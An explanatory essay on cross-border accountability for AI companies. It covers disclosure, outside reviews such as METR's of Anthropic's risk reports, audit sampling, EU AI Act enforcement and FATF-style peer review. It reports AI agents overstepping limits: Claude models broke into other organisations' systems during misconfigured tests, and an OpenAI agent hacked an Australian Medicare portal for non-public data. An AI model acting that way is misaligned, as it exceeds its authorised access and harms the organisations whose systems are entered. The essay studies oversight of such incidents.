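| Method | Who picks the evidence | What it could mean for the freelancer's platform |
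|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The company | A web page promising that a person reviews every appeal |
| Published report on a common form | The company, in answer to someone else's questions | Yearly numbers of suspensions, appeals and reversals |
| Outside review | The reviewer, within limits the company sets | Researchers read internal files by invitation |
| Independent audit | The auditor, under a contract or a law | An auditor draws cases at random from the decision log |
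| Inspection with legal powers | A public authority | Officials arrive unannounced and copy the log |

### When only the company knows

A company can report only the incidents it notices, even if it wants to be honest. In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests should have run without internet access but were misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. In August, while collecting files for an outside evaluator, staff came across a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts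 and found nothing else as serious.

While preparing files for an outsider, the company found something that its own search had missed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes another late discovery, an eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse.

A company can also find a problem and be slow to tell anyone. On 19 June 2026 an internal agent at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

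| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
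| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained the company had taken "way too long". Hollingworth (2026) added in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident might have affected three other government systems.

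A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. Under the EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it did, but the report would have gone to European authorities. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. The Australian government also lost nine days after the email arrived, which a staffed contact point for AI incidents might have saved.

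Australia can fix most of this without a treaty. It can require any company that sells AI services there to notify it promptly when the company's system enters an Australian network, and it can publish a contact address that someone monitors day and night. The government already plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

### Scoring public promises

Outsiders can compare a company's promises with what it publishes. In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous behaviour, report on what the models can do, and protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who steals them can use to run it. The White House did not set up a way to monitor the promises.

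Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check compliance from outside the companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with the other authors.

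The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its weights very well without saying so. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could weaken it, and companies promised to publish information in only one of the eight commitments. Still, each indicator on weights was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more than they did.

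High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them only because they had no models that produced either. Meta scored a point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company could also raise its score by publishing a new web page without changing anything else.

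A careful search of company documents found no adequate evidence for almost half of the promised items, which shows how little an outsider could confirm. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, explaining what they did about each one. The study cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no record of what they would have done otherwise.

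### Answers to the same questions

A common reporting form makes it harder for companies to write only about their strengths. In February 2025 the OECD launched one for the G7's Hiroshima code, with questions in seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. Twenty organisations published answers in the first round that April, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and several Japanese companies. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the answers. Many of the questions are open-ended, so two companies can describe similar practices in ways that are hard to compare.

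Outside researchers can also assess companies against a common set of criteria. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in the May 2024 edition. The researchers had changed the indicators and the list of companies, so the fall does not prove that individual companies became more secretive. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, while IBM scored 95, which suggests that the other companies could disclose far more.

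For freelance platforms, numbers would be more useful than written descriptions. Suppose two platforms of similar size each suspend 40,000 accounts a year, and one reports 6,000 appeals while the other reports 12. A regulator would know to check the second platform's appeals process first, although the form would not show why the numbers differ, and the platform may have miscounted.

### Inviting an outsider in

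Anthropic's dealings with METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, are a good example of voluntary outside review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as low. The 186-page report includes a review of the argument by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and so not an outside reviewer.

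In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, though mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

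This fairly light review produced a useful result. If the models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough to do great harm, the conclusion may not hold for the next model.

The review also depended on information that the public could not see. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested, and the public cannot check that finding. METR had to trust Anthropic's internal report because it did not examine the records behind it.

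METR had much better access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

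This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and describes the important redactions, as its agreement with the company allowed. So METR learned far more than it had in October but could publish less of its evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A second opinion is especially valuable here because the company would otherwise be the only judge of whether its models had crossed that threshold.

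METR has some influence. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) led Anthropic to revise an earlier report. METR (2026) found in May that another report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to change the public version.

Some critics think this falls far short of oversight. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have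 to step aside.

Gyges is right about authority, because METR can question and judge Anthropic but no one has to act on its verdict. The reviews still have value, since their criticism of Anthropic's reasoning was specific and a regulator could use it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries more about the state of the science. Talk of "auditing" seems premature to her because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The freelancer's platform would be much easier to audit, because people can usually agree on whether a message about killing an old logo was a threat, and they can count how often the agent gets such cases wrong.

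### Audits required by law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives large platforms less choice about who sees their evidence. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor access to their data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or justify not doing so. The first audit reports came out in late 2024.

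A platform cannot veto the report. It can remove confidential material from the published version, but the European Commission receives the full text. That solves part of METR's problem, because a public authority can read evidence that competitors cannot. Regulators elsewhere can read the published version for free, so country C would learn something about any platform large enough in Europe to need such a report, though the freelancer's platform is probably too small.

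Some of the duties are easy to audit, such as keeping a searchable archive of advertisements. Others are vague, such as the duty of platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against broad risks, including harm to elections and to people's mental health. An auditor needs a benchmark to judge whether a measure is effective. Legal powers give the auditor access but not a benchmark, and the easiest one to obtain is the platform's own.

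### How many decisions to check

An auditor with access to the platform's log still cannot read every decision. If a fault affects a share p of decisions and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding the fault at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the fault affects 1% of decisions and the auditor checks 50, the chance is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, so the auditor would probably miss it.

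| Cases checked | Fault in 5% of decisions | Fault in 1% | Fault in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | over 99% | 87% | 18% |
| 299 | over 99% | 95% | 26% |

An auditor needs a random sample of 299 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of cases, and 2,995 if the fault affects 0.1%. The size of the platform hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of the total, so 299 cases work about as well for 40,000 suspensions as for four million.

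The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault in the cases checked. An auditor who notices only half of the faults would need to check 598 cases instead of 299. A reviewer who saw the freelancer's threat score but not her message could have checked thousands of suspensions without finding anything wrong.

Finding a fault once does not show how common it is. Suppose that 5,000 of the platform's 40,000 suspensions, or 12.5%, are wrongful. A random sample of 200 would contain about 25 of them, and the auditor could estimate that the true share is between 8% and 17%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem. But if 2% of the suspended workers write in the freelancer's language, the sample will include only about four of them, so the auditor would need a separate, larger sample from that group.

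These figures are meaningless if the platform picks the cases. It could hand over 299 of its 35,000 justified suspensions, and the auditor would find no faults, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about 37 faults.

A company can cheat less obviously by leaving cases off the list the auditor samples from. To detect this, the auditor can collect complaints directly from suspended workers and look for each one in the log. The DSA requires all but small platforms to send the reasons for their content and account restrictions to a public database, so an auditor could also compare the database's total with the platform's. Country C could create a similar database under its own law.

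### Paying for private verification

Governments may not have enough skilled people to carry out these checks. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed what they call regulatory markets. A government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

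In the freelancer's case, country B might require that platforms suspend no more than one in a thousand blameless workers each year. One private regulator might test the agent before release, and another might sample its decisions every week. A regulator licensed by country B could also hold a licence from country C and check the platform once for both governments, without a treaty between them.

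*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification for developers of the most advanced AI, carried out by private bodies that a government authorises and oversees. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for compensation, when customers misuse their models. Ball wants the certifiers to examine the whole company, because developers update their models almost weekly and the idea of a single finished model may soon be out of date.

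This offer appeals most to a company that fears being sued. A developer with few worries about the courts in country C would gain little from a certificate there. The protection would also deprive victims of a possible source of compensation in exchange for what ought to be safer systems.

Under either plan, companies could look for the most lenient checker, and checkers would have a reason to be lenient because the companies would be their customers. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw licences from lax regulators, and Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. A government can only enforce these protections well if it sometimes reviews the checkers' work.

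An experiment in India suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make a large difference. Factories in Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. For one group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later it also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories in their group polluted less.

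The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI agent. But a regulator could apply all of these changes to the freelancer's platform, and the repeat measurements would be simple if the auditor kept a list of the cases it sampled.

The DSA deals with the conflict of interest more cautiously. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and must not audit it for more than ten years in a row.

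Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* goes further, drawing on the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The Board's decisions on individual cases bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. The article, written by a founding member of the Board, recommends that an overseer choose its own members and get its money from an industry-wide fund. Meta chose many of the Board's first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that pays for it. An industry-wide fund would prevent any one company from cutting off the overseer's money, but it would not help much if every company wanted a weaker overseer.

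### Inspectors and borders

An audit can fail even when the auditor is honest. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them in many countries. A German certification company, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the manufacturer's quality system for the European market. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. The manufacturer hid the silicone, and French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

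Public inspectors can arrive without warning, copy records and question staff. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can also order a large platform to explain its algorithms. But officials from one country cannot enter an office in another without that country's permission, and without a treaty they cannot make its regulator inspect the office for them.

Regulators have sometimes obtained access across a border without a treaty. American law requires inspections of the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, and China refused for years to let the inspectors examine firms there. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove Chinese companies from those exchanges if China kept refusing. The two countries' regulators signed an agreement in August 2022, and by December the Americans reported having full access for the first time.

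They could, however, withhold access to the American stock market, which Chinese companies badly wanted to stay in. Country C has much less to withhold, but it could still require the platform to let an approved auditor draw cases from its log, wherever the company stores it.

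## Attaching penalties and rewards without an international court

Suppose an approved auditor samples the platform's log and finds that one suspension in eight was wrongful. If the platform cares mainly about money, it will fix its agent only if not fixing it would cost more. No international court can impose that cost, but several other parties can.

| Lever | Who must act | What the company can lose or gain |
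|---|---|---|
| Market access | A government whose market the company wants | Sales in that market |
| Procurement | A public body or other large customer | A contract |
| Insurance | An insurer | Cover, or a lower premium |
| Peer pressure | Companies it works with or depends on | Membership, payment services, a place in an app store |
| Investor pressure | Shareholders and lenders | Capital, or the managers' jobs |
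| Public listing of laggards | Whoever compiles the list, and then whoever reads it | Reputation, and perhaps any of the above |

These measures also burden those who use them. A government that bans a popular service annoys its own voters, and a buyer that turns down the cheapest supplier pays more.

### Buyers, insurers and business partners

Governments in OECD countries spend roughly an eighth of GDP on goods, services and construction, so suppliers take their tenders seriously. A ministry can often ask for a test report without a new law. This could influence the model's provider in country A, which probably wants government customers, but it is unlikely to influence the freelancer's platform, which sells to private clients.

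A small country can sometimes rely on a larger buyer to penalize companies. In 2010 the World Bank and four regional development banks agreed that when one of them bars a company for fraud or corruption for more than a year, the others will normally bar it too. A company that cheats on a road contract in one country can therefore lose work in dozens of others. The banks could set common conditions for AI systems that governments buy with their loans, so that a small country would not have to threaten companies itself.

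Insurers have a reason to act because they pay for their customers' mistakes. They can charge a careless company more, refuse to cover it or insist on precautions. Suppose the platform wrongly suspends 5,000 workers a year and 250 of them win an average of $3,000, so the insurer pays out $750,000. If having a person check every suspension costs $400,000 and prevents four fifths of the errors, the checks save the insurer $600,000. The insurer could then offer a discount large enough to pay for them.

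But if most of the workers live in countries where they cannot realistically sue, the expected payout is close to zero and the insurer has no reason to ask about appeals. Insurance mostly passes on pressure that liability law has already created. Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability cover.

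Companies can put pressure on each other through contracts. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks wrote a common security standard for businesses that handle card numbers, and shops agree to it as a condition of taking cards. A shop that ignores it may face extra charges and eventually lose the ability to take cards. The freelancer's platform also depends on payment companies, app stores and a model provider, any of which could demand a working appeals process. But they would be punishing a paying customer on behalf of strangers, whereas the card networks enforce their standard because they and their banks lose money to fraud.

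Investors can replace directors or sell their shares, but, as Grant and Keohane noted, they have little reason to object to harm done to outsiders unless it might lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Some investors also lack the votes to replace directors. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders can embarrass the company but not overrule him.

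A public list of poor performers doesn't penalize them until somebody acts on it. If clients choose a platform on price and ignore how it treats freelancers, its managers will not worry much about ranking last. A list is more useful when a buyer, insurer or regulator has agreed in advance to treat a poor result as grounds for refusing business.

### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The American chemical industry's trade association later set up a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow principles and codes on safety, pollution and dealing with the public. Members reported on their own progress. In its first decade the programme had no outside certification and no real penalty for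 members that fell short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the US government's register of toxic emissions to compare members' factories with those of chemical companies outside the programme between 1987 and 1996. Companies with worse pollution records were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Since outsiders could not tell careful members from careless ones, a careless company could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner equipment.

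Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion in 2013, estimating that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. But in a separate study, they found that members had far fewer accidents. A likely explanation is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant and kill its staff, while pollution mostly harms people living nearby.

AI companies may behave the same way. They have their own reasons to prevent a model from leaking their secrets or deleting a customer's files, so voluntary standards could work well for those problems. Wrongful suspensions are more like pollution, because the platform makes the mistake and the freelancer loses the income. The chemical association eventually required outside certification. A platform association that wants its promises to be credible should probably require it from the start, along with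 a rule for expelling members.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act, made jointly by 27 countries, is the main example of a domestic law that attaches consequences to the conduct of foreign AI companies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act covers providers that put an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU.

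In the freelancer's case, the result depends on where she, the platform and its clients are. If country B is in the EU, the Act covers the platform as a deployer even though she lives outside. But it covers affected people only if they are in the EU, so she may be unable to use the rights it gives them. If country B is also outside the EU, the regulator would need to show that someone in the EU used the agent's output. The platform's European clients see which freelancers are available, but lawyers could dispute whether that counts as using the output. If the platform has no European business, the Act doesn't apply to it, although the model's provider may still have duties because it sells the same model in Europe.

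The Act also exempts systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, though it can still cover testing in real-world conditions.

The Act classes AI for managing workers and for controlling access to self-employment as high-risk, so the platform's agent would probably fall under the stricter duties, which lawmakers have delayed. *Chapter XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the maximum fines for breaching these and other duties. For most companies the maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies it is the lower of the two. The last two columns apply this rule to one large company and one small one.

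| Breach | Percentage or fixed sum | Ceiling at €20 billion turnover | Ceiling at €10 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned practice | 7% or €35 million | €1.4 billion | €700,000 |
| Breaking most other duties | 3% or €15 million | €600 million | €300,000 |
| Giving authorities misleading information | 1% or €7.5 million | €200 million | €100,000 |

The EU bases these fines on a company's worldwide turnover, so even when a company does little business in Europe, the EU has more leverage over it than its European sales alone would provide.

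National authorities or courts impose these fines, except on providers of general-purpose models, which the European Commission fines itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a deliberate or negligent breach. The same ceiling applies to a provider that ignores a request for documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a ceiling of 1% for those procedural failures, but the official text makes no such distinction.

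The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request a model's source code and weights, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators are doing. Unlike METR, which needed Anthropic's invitation and had to negotiate what it could publish, the Commission does not need to be invited, and a provider can be fined just for refusing access.

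Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can request under *Article 93* that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the initial evidence points to a breach.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of these powers came when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, and that the Office then sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor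 the use of their models.

The Commission had not opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026, so its inquiry was not an investigation in the strict legal sense, though news reports often call it one. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings might open in December or January.

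Opening proceedings would not be a finding of guilt. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to answer in writing and let it see the documents behind the findings. The EU's Court of Justice could then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

It is harder to say whether the Act covers what happened. Both companies were testing their models, and lawyers have argued that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption applies only before a model goes on the market, so much may depend on whether each model was already on sale. A model that broke into real companies was also arguably not confined to the laboratory, but nobody planned the break-ins as real-world tests, and a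 court might read that phrase narrowly.

Whatever the Commission decides, the requests have already required two American companies to explain themselves to a foreign authority or risk a fine, without relying on an AI treaty. This meets two of Bovens's three parts of accountability, but the third, consequences, is still only a possibility.

### From the maximum fine to a likely one

The Digital Services Act gives a better idea of how large the consequences might be, since the Commission has enforced it for longer. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million. In July 2026, a few months after fining the online marketplace Temu €200 million, it fined Temu's Chinese rival AliExpress €550 million over unsafe and counterfeit goods, the largest fine so far (ABC News, *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and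 counterfeit goods*, 2026). The Commission also told AliExpress to submit a plan for fixing the problem by October.

AliExpress belongs to Alibaba, whose annual turnover is well over €100 billion. The record €550 million fine was less than a tenth of the maximum based on the whole group's turnover. The Commission imposed it more than two years after opening the case in March 2024.

A simple calculation shows why the difference between maximum and actual fines matters. Suppose a company with €20 billion in annual turnover can gain €60 million by skipping a safety check that the AI Act requires. The maximum fine is 3%, or €600 million. If the company cares only about money, it will carry out the check when

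> chance of being fined × size of the fine > gain from skipping the check

At the maximum fine, the chance must be higher than 60 ÷ 600, or 10%. If fines are typically a quarter of the maximum, the company expects to pay €150 million, and the chance must be higher than 60 ÷ 150, or 40%.

| Typical fine | Amount | Chance of a fine needed to deter the company |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | €600 million | More than 10% |
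| Half of it | €300 million | More than 20% |
| A quarter | €150 million | More than 40% |
| A tenth | €60 million | Even certainty only cancels the gain |

A 40% chance of a fine being imposed and upheld is hard to reach because several steps must all succeed. If the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing the missing check, a 60% chance of then proving the breach, and an 80% chance of having the fine upheld in court, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. That is more than enough if the regulator imposes the maximum fine, but far too little if it imposes a quarter of that amount.

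Staffing affects the first two of those figures. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph calls the Office badly under-resourced and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Hiring them would cost far less than the fines their work might justify and would make small fines more effective.

The longer a breach lasts, the larger the fine needed to deter it. If the company skips the check for three years before anyone notices, it gains €180 million, so a €150 million fine wouldn't deter it even if the fine were certain. The Act lets national authorities consider a company's gains when they set a fine. For general-purpose models, it requires the Commission to consider how long the breach lasted but does not mention gains. A sensible regulator would estimate the gain, then multiply it to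 account for the offenders it doesn't catch. If it catches one in five, the fine has to be more than five times the gain.

Withdrawal from the market can be a bigger threat than a fine. If the company earns €4 billion a year in the EU and keeps a quarter of it as profit, three months off the market costs it €250 million. If it expects both that loss and the €150 million fine, it stands to lose €400 million, and the chance of being penalised only has to exceed 15% to deter it. The Commission may be reluctant to use this power, though, because European businesses that rely on the model would suffer at once.

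Most managers don't decide whether to obey the law by weighing the odds, as the calculation assumes. Many obey because it is the law, or because a scandal would end their careers. The calculation is most useful for judging companies under heavy competitive pressure, where a manager who wants to carry out the check has to explain to colleagues why a rival that skipped it released its model first.

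### When another government retaliates

A foreign company can also ask its own government for help. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reports that American lawmakers asked for a Section 301 investigation of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose tariffs on countries whose practices the United States finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

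Donald Trump announced such an investigation on 24 July 2026, a day after the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reports that he predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and promised that the penalties against American companies would be entirely reversed. The announcement changes the calculation for European governments even before any tariff is imposed, and the tariff would be paid by carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with Google.

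The United States has also targeted individuals. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. It did the same to four people from organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. These bans may discourage officials elsewhere from enforcing similar laws.

So a fine's effectiveness depends on both how much the company loses and whether the regulator's own government is willing to bear retaliation. The EU has one of the largest markets in the world and can retaliate in turn, but Country C could do very little about a tariff on its main export. This is a serious weakness in any regime that relies on domestic law alone. If many countries enforced a rule together, it would be harder to punish them for it.

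### The Financial Action Task Force

The strongest precedent for that kind of joint enforcement is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members and no founding treaty. It publishes 40 Recommendations on matters such as how banks identify customers and report suspicious payments. They are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to following them.

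FATF checks whether countries meet its standards through mutual evaluation, in which officials from other countries examine a country's system. They first read its laws and grade them against each Recommendation. They then visit for a few weeks, interview police, regulators and bankers, and grade how well the system works in practice. A country can have excellent laws and still do badly if it has never prosecuted a launderer. All the members discuss the report before FATF publishes it.

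A country with poor enough grades usually gets about a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF can place it on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The country agrees to an action plan with deadlines and reports back several times a year, and inspectors visit again before it can leave the list. FATF puts the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on a black list and asks all countries to take protective measures against them.

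When the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey-lists a country, banks elsewhere may ask more questions about payments to and from it, charge more or drop customers there, because their own regulators could punish them for handling illicit money. FATF itself does not fine the country or tell banks to stop dealing with it. South Africa's parliament rushed through changes to several laws in December 2022 to avoid being listed. FATF listed the country anyway in February 2023 and removed it in October 2025, after it completed its action plan.

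Estimates of how much a listing costs differ widely. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper covering 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The Inter-American Development Bank's 2026 estimate was much smaller, at 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $50 billion, the IMF figure equals $3.8 billion, while the Inter-American Development Bank's equals about $160 million to $325 million a quarter. Even if the quarterly loss lasted a full year, it would total $650 million to $1.3 billion, at most about a third of the IMF figure.

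Some researchers doubt that markets react much. Matthew Collin and two colleagues found in 2016 that listed countries received up to 10% fewer international payments but sent as many as before. A 2017 study by Anna Balakina and colleagues found no general stigma effect on capital flows to blacklisted countries. The political scientist Mark Nance has argued that much of FATF's influence comes from officials learning from each other during the reviews, and that explanations centred on coercion leave this out.

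The dispute is hard to settle because FATF does not list countries at random. A country with weak banks and corrupt officials may lose investors whether or not FATF lists it, and investors may leave when the bad report appears, months before the listing. The 7.6% figure is probably best treated as a high estimate. But a government doesn't know in advance what a listing will cost, and fear of a large loss may be enough to get a law through parliament.

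Better laws have not always reduced crime. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to make them work. It has also acknowledged that banks sometimes stop serving whole groups of customers, including charities and migrants sending money home, and that some governments have used its rules to harass non-profit organisations.

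The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, runs a similar system without a list. Its standards on how much capital banks must hold are also non-binding, but more than 100 countries have adopted versions of them. Its members review each other's rules too. In 2014 the reviewers graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but it suffered no penalty. Basel standards spread partly because the American and British authorities agreed on common rules in 1987 and were prepared to apply them to foreign banks in their markets, which gave other countries a strong reason to join in.

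### Copying the model for AI

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would set minimum standards for civilian AI, check whether each country's regulator enforces them, and certify the countries that pass. National regulators would inspect the companies. Participating countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

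Aviation already has something close to this. In 2007 the EU banned every Indonesian airline from its airspace because it did not trust Indonesia's aviation authority to supervise them. The EU made its first exceptions in 2009, after the authority had improved, and lifted the last restrictions in 2018. The ban was hard on careful airlines, but it gave the whole Indonesian industry a reason to want a better regulator.

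Certification would help the freelancer by putting pressure on country B. If B's regulator never looked at how platforms treat foreign workers, B could lose its certificate, and all its AI companies would have trouble selling abroad. Those companies would probably complain to their government more effectively than she could. The international organisation would also have less to examine, because there are far fewer regulators than AI companies.

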